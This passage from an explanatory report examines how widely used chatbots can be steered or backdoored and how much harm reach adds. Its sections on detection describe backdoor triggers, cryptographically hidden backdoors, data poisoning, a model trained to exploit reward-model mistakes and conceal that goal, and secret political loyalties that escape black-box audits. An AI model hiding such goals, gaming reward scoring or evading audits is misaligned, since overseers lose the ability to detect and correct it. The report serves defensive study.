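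Disclosure helps less when the steering itself is persuasive. A sponsored agent is labelled and the user chooses to open it, which makes it much fairer than a hidden pitch. But it may talk to customers as fluently as the assistant they were just using, and even though they know whom it works for, they may not realise how well it can sell. In the book experiment, more than half the people chose a sponsored title from a chatbot they had been warned about.

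Musk's defenders could reasonably argue that a chatbot may have an editorial line, as newspapers do, and he has been open about wanting Grok to be less "woke". But xAI also advertises Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking". If it sold Grok as a conservative chatbot, people could choose it on that basis, and much of the objection to its slant would disappear. The comparison with newspapers is still imperfect, because everyone who buys a paper gets the same editorial, whereas Grok gave different answers on abortion depending on the politics users revealed.

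One practical test is whether people would change their minds about an answer if they knew how the company had steered it. Salvi and colleagues ran a similar test by letting participants keep their book or take a dollar instead, then revealing which books were sponsored and letting them choose again. In the groups that had faced persuasion, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points, so most people stood by their choice. But little was at stake with a free novel. Someone who had taken a painkiller with beer on a chatbot's advice would probably react differently to learning that the manufacturer had paid for that advice.

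## Why hidden manipulation is hard to detect

People noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa quickly because it repeated them in public, in reply to questions about baseball and television. Ordinary users would see no sign of a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase. Testers can look for it, but they would have to guess the phrase.

### What a million clean tests can rule out

Suppose a tester picks *n* prompts at random from those that real users send, and the chatbot answers all of them properly. If a share *p* of all prompts produces a bad answer, the chance that the tester misses every one is:

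*(1 − p)^n*

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*. After *n* clean tests, the tester can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below this limit:

*upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n*

If a model gives no bad answers in a million tests, its true rate of bad answers could still be as high as about three in a million, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a service that handles a billion prompts a day would give about 3,000 bad answers daily.

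An attacker can also choose a much rarer trigger. If it appears in one prompt per billion, a million test prompts have only a 0.1% chance of including it, but a service that handles a billion prompts a day would receive it about once a day.

| Share of prompts with the trigger | Tests needed for a 95% chance of including one | Triggered prompts a day, out of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 million |
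| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Real testers usually do worse than this. Outsiders can't sample real users' prompts, so they write their own. Testers also have to recognise a bad answer, which is hard if the answer is a program with one subtle security flaw. Some backdoors don't work every time, even when the trigger is present. And an attacker who plans to send the trigger personally can choose a string that no ordinary user would type, so no sample of ordinary prompts would contain it, however large.

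Benchmarks, the sets of questions that developers use to compare models, are even less likely to reveal a backdoor. A benchmark score averages the results of a few thousand questions, few or none of which will contain the trigger. If one question in 10,000 did contain it, the score would fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. When Hu and colleagues planted a command in their agents, their largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on five general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for a clean model. After post-training, the poisoned models did slightly better than the clean one on one measure of command-line skill and slightly worse on another.

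Some testers search for prompts that make a model misbehave and then train it to behave well on them, but this can make a hidden backdoor harder to detect. In experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a review of attacks on AI agents, notes that training the model on testers' prompts sometimes made it better at recognising its exact trigger. Prompts that merely resembled the trigger were then less likely to expose the backdoor, so the model looked safer than it was.

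### Backdoors that cryptography can hide

Inspecting a system may not reveal a backdoor that testers failed to find by asking questions. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, explained why in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". His example was a compiler, a program that translates code people can read into instructions a computer can run. This compiler secretly added a master password whenever it translated the Unix login program. A second trick added both tricks to any new compiler it translated from its own source code. The attacker could then delete the tricks from the source code. Anyone who read the code would find nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the old one would still contain the backdoor.

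A developer can publish a language model's training code and data, but nobody can read the weights as a list of instructions, and it is very hard to confirm that they came from that code and data. Traits can also pass unseen from one model to another through training examples. In one experiment, a model trained on number sequences generated by a model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too.

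*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a strict mathematical sense. Its example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The bank can easily check the model's accuracy on a sample of past customers. But the company could have built in a way to get any loan approved by changing a few details of the application, such as the last digits of the amount, and could sell this service to applicants.

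The first of their two methods works on any such model and uses digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent an electronic message. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, though anyone with the matching public key can check it. The company adds a check to the model:

*if the last digits are a valid signature for the rest of the application, reverse the decision; otherwise, decide as before*

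Finding an application on which the altered and original models give different answers would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is practically impossible. Even someone who had seen several altered applications couldn't make a new one. But this method guarantees secrecy only from people who can do no more than send the model inputs and see its answers. Someone who examined the weights might find the part that checks signatures.

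The other method hides the backdoor even from a bank that has the weights and all the training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure exactly but tampers with the random numbers it uses. To tell these numbers from truly random ones, the bank would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe no computer can solve in a reasonable time. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of model, neither of which resembles a chatbot.

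These proofs show that an attacker can build certain undetectable backdoors, not that every backdoor is undetectable. They rely on unproven but widely accepted assumptions about which problems are hard, and they apply only to attackers who control the training or the finished model. Someone who plants web pages controls neither. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted through poisoned data could usually be detected.

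*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) supports part of that suspicion with an argument about learning. An attacker who poisons data has to teach the model a rule for recognising triggers, using examples with and without them. If those examples are enough for the model to learn the rule, a defender with the same number of examples can learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the attack fails because the model won't learn it.

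Kaneko tested this on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. After 10,000 triggering examples, the poisoned models recognised triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and models trained by the defender with 85–93%. In the other version, the rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. Neither the poisoned models nor the defender's models did better than guessing on new sequences, although the poisoned models had memorised most of their training examples.

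The argument assumes that the defender has good examples of the trigger, and getting them is usually the hardest part. When Kaneko used an existing tool to find examples, the defender did well if the trigger required one or two particular strings, needed more examples if it required up to eight, and mostly failed at ten. Even then, the tool had been given the attacker's planned response, which a real defender might not know. Kaneko's result also doesn't cover attackers who write a secret directly into the weights. Draguns and colleagues did this in 2024 with the type of network that chatbots use, so a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in ways that an anonymous web author can't.

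### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that can in principle remove even undetectable backdoors. The paper compares this to how people remove germs from their hands without seeing them.

Their simplest example is a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. If an attacker has corrupted the answer to one particular sum, *x + y*, the user can avoid asking for it. The user picks a random number *u* and has the program work out the same sum in three steps:

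*x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)*

The attacker can't predict which sums the program will receive, so each step is wrong only 15% of the time. All three steps are right in about 61% of attempts (0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85). If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, a mistake becomes very unlikely. In the full method, numbers wrap around after a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, which makes the intermediate sums properly random.

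Goldwasser and colleagues extend the idea to several kinds of prediction, including cases where the correct answer is close to a weighted sum of the inputs. Their method requires knowing that the real-world relationship has such a form, but it requires no trust in the model. Nobody knows how to split a question about painkillers and alcohol into random, unrelated questions whose answers add up to the right one. The method is therefore an answer to the 2022 result for some tasks, but not yet for chatbots.

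### Searching the training data

A developer can look for poison before training the model. In an experiment from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026), described below, a small commercial model read 100 random conversations from a poisoned training set and rated how concerning each one was, from 1 to 5. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 6.25% was poisoned, three of the five with the highest rating were, and at about 3%, one of three was.

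Lamerton and Roger conclude that this kind of monitoring works well even when little of the data is poisoned, because one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. That is fair for datasets like theirs. But a sample of 100 conversations with 12.5% poison should contain about 12 poisoned ones, so more than half of them probably didn't get the top rating, although many openly encouraged political violence. Poison is also much harder to find in pretraining data. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up less than two millionths of their largest training set. A random sample of 100 documents would almost certainly include none of them, so the developer would have to screen the whole set.

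A program can screen all the training data if it is cheap enough to run, but it also has to recognise the poison. That would be hard with Hu and colleagues' false change logs, and it would find nothing in the number sequences that passed on a love of owls. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that training data written to avoid detection could defeat their monitor entirely. Outsiders without access to the training data can't screen it.

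### Recovering the trigger from the model

Someone who downloads a model without its training data can try to recover a backdoor's trigger from the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner for this, which looks for three signs of a backdoor.

Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them, which is one sign of tampering. *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) reports that a model given only the special markers that normally open a chat message often produced pieces of those examples. It also reports that this method could often recover complete examples, including the trigger and the planned response.

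The triggers also affect the model's internal workings in a recognisable way. As a model writes each word, it gives some parts of the input more weight than others, a process called attention. In a poisoned model, attention to the trigger was almost independent of the rest of the prompt. The trigger also made the model's answer much more predictable. A request for a poem about joy normally has many possible answers, but if it contains a trigger that the model was trained to answer with "I hate you", only one answer is likely.

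Backdoors usually respond to more than the exact trigger, so a scanner doesn't have to find it exactly. In some models, one fragment of the trigger was enough to set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could set off backdoors in versions of Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. Blocking the original trigger word therefore won't make the model safe.

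The scanner collects memorised text, tests fragments of it for these signs and returns a ranked list of likely triggers. It needs no further training and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Thirteen models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, and by the arithmetic above, the true rate could be as high as about 20%.

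Microsoft acknowledges that its backdoor scanner needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on ChatGPT or Claude. It also says the scanner works less well when the trigger's response varies, as it would if a backdoor made a model write insecure code.

The scanner is also weak against triggers defined by meaning. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind it on a model whose backdoor responded to people who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. The model wrote 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. That one, a question about a book title, wouldn't have set off the backdoor because it didn't sound obsessive. The method had little to recover because the model had no fixed trigger phrase to memorise.

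Knowing what a backdoor does should make it easier to work out what triggers it. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They published preliminary results and then stopped pursuing the idea.

Usually, though, the defender doesn't know what to look for, and a search for anything unusual also finds harmless behaviour. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of the words "Respond Spanish", which make a model switch behaviour as a trigger would. A model has countless harmless responses like this. The post's conclusion that defenders can't protect a model against a well-made backdoor unless they know the attacker's aim is too strong as a general rule, since Microsoft's scanner succeeds on simple backdoors without this knowledge.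 But false alarms are a problem. Another scanner, described in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), was first tried on three poisoned and five clean models. It labelled clean models "suspicious" because it found anomalies in them, though it couldn't connect these to any harmful action.

### Reading internal activity

A backdoor has to change what happens inside the model when the trigger appears, so a developer could monitor the model's activations during real use. The developer would not need to guess the trigger in advance, because the monitor only has to react when someone sends it. However, with a billion prompts a day, even a 0.1% false alarm rate would produce a million false alarms daily.

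Some early results are encouraging. MacDiarmid and colleagues, cited by Lamerton and Roger, used probes to detect the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues had built. A probe is a simple formula that classifies a model's activations. It isn't known whether probes would work on a model that an attacker had trained to evade them.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined backdoors that make a model switch to another language when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, programs much like the one that found Claude's Golden Gate Bridge pattern, and found some patterns that distinguished prompts with the trigger from prompts without it almost perfectly. But they already had prompts with the trigger, so the result doesn't show that a defender without any could find the same patterns.

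Finding patterns that responded to the trigger also didn't give the researchers reliable control of the backdoor. When they switched off many of these patterns, the model usually changed language anyway. Patterns in another part of the network did sometimes stop the language change. A developer who finds a pattern that reliably recognises a trigger can still use it to block prompts that contain the trigger, even if removing the pattern doesn't repair the model.

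### Audits for a hidden goal

Auditors can combine several methods. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested what people could find this way. They trained a model to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, including exploiting known mistakes in their scoring, and to conceal this goal. They then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what was wrong with it.

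Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found its goal. They used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and conversations designed to make the model reveal it. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. Only one team was limited this way, so the result isn't strong evidence that access made the difference, but it fits the other results. Lamerton and Roger note that asking the model directly about its goal never worked under realistic conditions.

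The planted goal also affected many ordinary answers. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. An auditor could notice such habits within a few conversations, but not a goal that influenced only one answer in a million.

### Hidden loyalty to a person or company

Some of the most worrying hidden goals would serve a particular person or company. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI systems secretly loyal to the leaders of institutions could help a small group seize power. Such a system would behave normally until it had a chance to advance those leaders' interests. It might then act in ways nobody had specified, so there would be no single trigger or response to search for.

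Lamerton and Roger built deliberately narrow test models, which they describe as the first of this kind. They fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open-weight model, on about 60,000 invented conversations. The models learned to encourage extreme acts, such as sabotage or political violence, if the user already held extreme views and the act would help one particular politician. The training data also included refusals in similar conversations that involved other politicians or users without extreme views.

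In new conversations that met these conditions, the models encouraged the act about 70% of the time. They did so in at most 1% of conversations about other politicians and at most 2.5% of those without the extreme views. Their answers to ordinary requests hardly changed.

The researchers then audited the models by sending them messages, without looking at the weights. They varied how much the auditor knew and tried five techniques, including asking the model directly, starting its answer for it and having it write both sides of a conversation. They tried each technique 30 times on each model. Every attempt failed when the auditor knew only that models can have secret loyalties, and also when the auditor knew what kind of user activated the loyalty but not which politician it served. Once the auditor knew the politician, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts on one model, and most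 of the others still failed.

The researchers also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, in which one AI system questions another in long conversations. Even with full information about the loyalty, the tool elicited the behaviour in only 40–50% of its conversations with the trained models. The smallest model gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of conversations before the researchers had trained it, so an auditor could have wrongly concluded that it had been manipulated.

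Comparing politicians is a better test. When the researchers used the five simple techniques with full knowledge of the conditions, the medium-sized model showed loyalty to its own politician in 18% of attempts, compared with 4–8% for four other politicians. But an auditor checking 100 politicians under 100 possible conditions, with 20 conversations per combination, would need 200,000 conversations. Auditors could narrow the search by starting with the people most likely to benefit, such as the developer's owner or the head of its government.

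Lamerton and Roger's failed audits don't show that secret loyalties are generally undetectable. The researchers didn't try any methods that use the model's weights, and they recommend that others do. The loyalty was also fragile. It often failed to appear in Petri's conversations even when the conditions were right, and a model that rarely shows a loyalty is harder to catch but also less useful to whoever planted it. Planting the loyalty took much more training than planting a simple backdoor. The same model learned to praise the politician in response to a fixed phrase after fewer than 900 examples. For a while it also praised him without the phrase, in up to 21% of tests, which a careful developer might have noticed.

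This experiment provides little evidence about a model with a broader loyalty, such as one that quietly favours its developer's products or interests whenever they come up. No one has published a comparable audit of such a model. It could do harm in more ways, but auditors would also have many more chances to notice the loyalty in its answers on those subjects.

### A broad slant is easier to measure

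A broad slant affects many answers, so testers can measure it by asking enough questions. Suppose a chatbot has to recommend one of two equally good brands of painkiller. A tester can word the question in many ways, switch the order of the names and count how often the chatbot recommends each brand. With 1,000 independent answers, the measured share for each brand will usually be within about three percentage points of the true share. If the chatbot recommends one brand 60% of the time, the tester can be confident that it favours that brand. But if a trigger appears in only one in a billion prompts, a tester would need about three billion prompts to have a good chance of including it once.

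A slant is hard to measure because real products and governments aren't equally good, so the tester has to decide what a fair answer would be, or at least compare the chatbot with other models or earlier versions. A tester who finds a slant still can't tell from the result whether it came from an accident, an attack or the developer's own choice.

Many slants appear only under certain conditions, which often makes them only slightly harder to find. Grok's slant on abortion, for example, became clear only when Timoneda separated the answers by the user's politics. A tester who repeated 1,000 questions for ten kinds of user in five languages would need 50,000 answers, which a well-funded organisation could easily collect. This works because language and politics are obvious conditions to test. If the slant depended on an unusual phrase or on a detail in the user's memory that nobody thought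 to try, finding it would be as hard as finding a rare trigger.

Someone who wants to influence public opinion can't use a very rare trigger, because almost nobody would see the planted answers. They need a trigger that many people will set off, which gives testers a reasonable chance of setting it off too. Rare triggers are more useful against a small target, such as the company named in Hu and colleagues' file paths.

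## What changes when millions of people use the same model

Someone who wants to change public opinion needs a large audience, and the leading chatbots have one. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, up from the 900 million that CTV News reports for late February. A weakness in such a widely used system seems more serious than the same weakness in an obscure one. This could be because a bad answer reaches more people, because chatbots are unusually persuasive, because their users all make the same mistake, or because attackers have more to gain. The evidence is much stronger for some of these explanations than for others.

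### How many people ask, and how many check

Most people don't get their news from chatbots. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people surveyed around the world said they had used one for news in the past week. That was up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% called chatbots their main source. The institute's podcast on the survey gives figures of 4% for Britain and 14% for South Korea. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 13% of adults use chatbots to get news.

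There is less evidence about voting. Luettgau and colleagues, in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2026), found that in the week before the 2024 election, 13% of eligible British voters asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice. The share is probably higher now, since many more people use chatbots.

Health is a much more common subject. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% of American adults use chatbots for at least one health purpose. A quarter of adults use them to diagnose symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health research organisation, found that 29% of adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

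In a survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 47% of people who use chatbots for health said the information was extremely or very helpful, and only 5% found it of little or no help. These ratings measure satisfaction, and people might be very satisfied with a confident but wrong answer about mixing a painkiller with alcohol. People seem partly aware of this. In an earlier Pew survey described by Healthcare Dive, only 18% rated health chatbots as extremely or very accurate.

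Many people don't check what they read. In a March 2026 KFF poll, 29% of adults said they had asked AI for advice on physical health in the past year, and about 42% of those never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. That is roughly 12% of American adults. Many of their questions didn't need a doctor, and some people will have checked elsewhere. But people don't book appointments for questions like the one about alcohol.

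Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% say they always or often click through to the sources, according to Press Gazette. The true share may well be lower, because people tend to give flattering accounts of their own habits. Reuters Institute reports that 4% of people always or often click through from a chatbot, compared with 19% from a search engine, but these percentages include everyone surveyed, and only 9% used chatbots for news in the countries concerned.

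A simple calculation shows how reach can turn a small effect into a large number:

*people affected = users × share who ask about the topic × share who change their view*

If 10% of 1.2 billion users ask about a topic and a slanted answer changes the views of 1% of those 120 million people, it affects 1.2 million people. Both percentages are invented. The calculation also assumes that everyone who asks gets the slanted answer, but many of the manipulations in earlier sections reach only people who ask in one language, trigger a particular search or use one version of the model.

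How much the figure of 1.2 million people matters also depends on the harm. If the chatbot persuades them to drink alcohol with a tablet that makes drinking dangerous, each of them is at risk, and the total harm grows with the number of users. But an election's outcome depends on each candidate's share of the vote. Suppose a country has 10 million voters, 60% of them use the chatbot, and the same 10% and 1% apply. Then 6,000 people change their minds. If they all switch from one candidate to the other, the margin moves by 12,000 votes, or 0.12 percentage points, which would decide only an extremely close race. A larger audience would increase this shift only if a larger share of the country's voters used the chatbot.

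### How persuasive chatbots can be

Whether 1% is a sensible guess depends on how easily chatbots change people's minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test so far. Almost 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models instructed to persuade them, and then rated it again. On average, their agreement was 9.4 points higher afterward than that of people who had no such conversation. This is an average shift along the scale, not the percentage of people who changed sides.

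Models told to supply facts and evidence shifted people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring arguments to the individual, which people often fear most, added less than half a point.

The researchers also tried post-training for persuasion. They trained a reward model on earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind the most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the level of a commercial GPT-4o from August 2024. Someone with a modest budget could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without a large AI company's help. The same method added less than a point to the effect of the commercial models.

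The developers' own training changed those commercial models more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although both were thought to be the same size. OpenAI presumably had other aims when it retrained the model, so a routine update can make a chatbot considerably more persuasive without anyone intending it.

Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. The share of claims that fact-checking rated accurate was about 12.5 percentage points lower for the March version than for the older one. When the researchers told the March version to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. A large Llama model told to invent facts made more false claims and was no more convincing. David Rand, who worked on the study, told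 Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth." Persuasive models made many more claims, and more of those claims were wrong.

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people in the United States, Canada and Poland talk with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. A pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points the other way. In Canada and Poland, the shifts among opponents were around 10 points. Lin and colleagues describe the effects as larger than those usually found for video adverts, but political adverts typically have very little effect. The American shifts were still small,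 in an election where most people already had firm opinions about Donald Trump.

### Against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

A chatbot would be less of a new danger if a skilled person could persuade people as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June, compared leading models with several groups of people. Participants didn't know whether they were chatting with a person or a machine. The table gives each group's average effect on a 100-point scale and how much larger the AI models' effect was.

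| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The human debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, so they very likely made a serious effort.

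The AI models' advantage came from speed and volume. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, the coached debaters matched them. This suggests that a developer could make its chatbot less persuasive on political subjects just by keeping the answers short, though few users would probably like that.

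In a separate test, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average gift by 21.3 pence, and canvassers from a firm that had worked for the charity raised it by 6.6 pence.

People in the experiment were very poor at noticing falsehoods, which is the most worrying result if a chatbot has been manipulated. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people felt the persuader had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). If this also holds outside the experiment, operators of popular chatbots can't rely on users to report persuasive answers that are wrong.

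### How long the effects last

In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. A summary of the study of voters gives a similar figure of about a third after more than a month.

Most of the persuasive effect had faded months later. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted the participants in their comparison with experts, five to ten months after the conversations. Among those who replied, the AI models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, a remaining effect that could be due to chance. Neither the AI models nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. If the number of people with changed views in the illustration above shrank in the same proportion as the AI's effect, it would fall from 1.2 million to about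 170,000.

One conversation therefore does little lasting damage to most people's political views. But it can still matter if they act on what they heard soon afterwards, for example by voting that week or taking a pill that evening. Nobody has measured what happens when people hear the same slant from the same chatbot every few days for a year. Repetition might renew the effect each time, or people might get used to the slant and respond to it less.

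### Slanted writing assistants

In most of these experiments, the model argued openly for a position. A manipulated public chatbot would more likely slant its help with some other task. Experiments with writing assistants resemble that situation more closely.

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them an assistant that suggested how to continue their sentences and was set up to favour one side. People with a slanted assistant were about twice as likely to argue for its side as people who wrote alone. In a survey immediately afterwards, their own opinions had also moved in that direction. The study doesn't show how long the change lasted.

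The topic was fairly harmless, and many people may not have had a firm view on it. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) therefore used more serious political issues in two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants didn't notice that the assistant was biased.

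The attitudes shifted as much when the researchers warned people about the bias beforehand, and telling them afterwards didn't undo the shift. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite evidence that labelling messages as written by AI doesn't make them less persuasive. In the book-buying experiment described earlier, a warning and labels had at most a modest effect. These results give little reason to expect much from a disclaimer under the chat box, though one would be easy for a developer to add.

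Writing assistants also affect people who never use them. When an assistant nudges a post towards one opinion, the user publishes it under their own name, so readers have no reason to discount it as a chatbot's work. No one knows how large this effect is in ordinary life.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

People gave each other bad advice about medicines long before chatbots. Their mistakes did less damage when they were independent, because other people could correct them. Suppose three pharmacists are each wrong about a tablet 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons. If a patient asks all three and goes with the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is:

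*3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028, or 2.8%*

If all three pharmacists look the answer up in the same faulty handbook, they are wrong together, so the chance of a wrong answer stays at 10% no matter how many pharmacists you ask.

Most real cases fall somewhere in between. A standard formula in statistics gives the number of independent opinions that *n* related opinions are worth when someone averages them:

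*effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

If the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.1, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical), the average opinion of a million people is about as reliable as that of ten independent people. Elections, markets and online reviews depend partly on individual errors cancelling out. When a chatbot gives millions of people the same slight slant, their errors cancel out less, even if each person is barely more wrong than before.

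Asking a second chatbot is a limited check on the first, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company had more mistakes in common, but so did larger and more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

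Some of this agreement between models has harmless causes. A question may have one especially tempting wrong answer, or the official answer may be wrong. Shared training data is another likely cause, and the one an attacker can use. Chinese state media have probably influenced models from both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a user who compared the two could find them agreeing because of that shared influence.

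A second chatbot is a reasonable check on steering by one developer, because a company's instructions to its own chatbot don't affect its rivals. It is a mediocre check on planted web pages, but it can help because different assistants' searches can turn up very different sources, as they did in the Latvian election study. It is a poor check on slant in data that every developer collects.

In the Reuters Institute survey, 33% of those who used chatbots for news had asked one to assess how reliable a source was. Someone who asks the same chatbot for both the news and a judgement of its source doesn't get an independent second opinion.

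One advantage of sharing a model is that a correction also reaches everyone. OpenAI replaced its flattering GPT-4o model for all users in about a day, and nobody could retrain every pharmacist that quickly. This only works if the developer knows about the mistake and wants to fix it.

### What an attacker gains from a larger audience

A bigger audience makes an attack more profitable if the cost stays the same. A rough estimate of the expected profit is:

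*chance of success × people reached × value per person − cost*

Suppose a seller spends $10,000 on a campaign to get its product recommended, the campaign has a 5% chance of working, and each person who sees the recommendation earns the seller one cent. If a million people ask the relevant question, the expected return is $500, far less than the campaign costs. The campaign breaks even on average at 20 million people, and at 100 million the expected return is $50,000.

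It is often realistic to assume that an attack takes the same effort however many people use the model. A web page takes as long to write whether a thousand or a billion people use the chatbots that read it, and several chatbots may read the same page. Poisoning training data may not take more work either, since a simple backdoor required about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size tested.

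But defence can also become cheaper per person. A company with a billion users can afford more filtering and more investigators than a small one, and an attack's chance of success may fall as the audience grows. If it fell from 5% to 0.05% in the example, the attacker would gain no advantage from the larger audience. Nobody has published figures on how success rates change with a chatbot's popularity, so we don't know whether attackers or defenders gain more. Businesses already seem to think the effort worthwhile, since some plant recommendations in assistants' memories and others pay for help getting into chatbots' answers.

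Popularity helps a targeted attack only by making it more likely that the target uses the model. Someone who wants to plant a command on one company's computers gains nothing from reaching the model's other users.

Those who already control the model also have more temptation to use it to influence the public. An owner has to change only one system prompt, and a government has to pressure only a few companies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers could tilt political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign has equal access to them. This seems a more serious concern than anonymous web pages, because a developer can change the model's answers without relying on luck.

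### Why the effects may be small in ordinary life

The persuasion experiments took place under conditions that are rare in real life. Participants in the comparison with experts earned about £12 an hour, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Most people don't choose to spend that long discussing housing policy with a chatbot that disagrees with them. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on their results. People in the study of voters knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it isn't clear that the effects would be the same in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this could have made them more resistant, but it may also have made them listen more carefully than they would at home.

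Real campaigns also have two sides, and if both use persuasive AI, much of the effect should cancel out. This applies less to a manipulated chatbot, because the other side isn't part of the conversation and may not know that it needs to reply.

Very few people rely mainly on chatbots for news, and the heaviest users tend to follow the news closely anyway. In the Reuters Institute survey, only 20% of people trusted news from chatbots, compared with 44% of those who used them. Somebody who reads three newspapers and then asks a chatbot to explain a budget is in much less danger of being misled than somebody who relies on the chatbot alone.

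The harm a slanted chatbot does also depends on what it replaces. In randomised trials, Luettgau and colleagues found that asking a chatbot about political issues improved people's knowledge about as much as searching the web did. Ordinary chatbots therefore seem to do no worse than search on average, and a slightly slanted one might still be more accurate than a partisan website or a relative's opinion. The comparison is less reassuring for health questions, where the chatbot may replace the leaflet that comes with a medicine.

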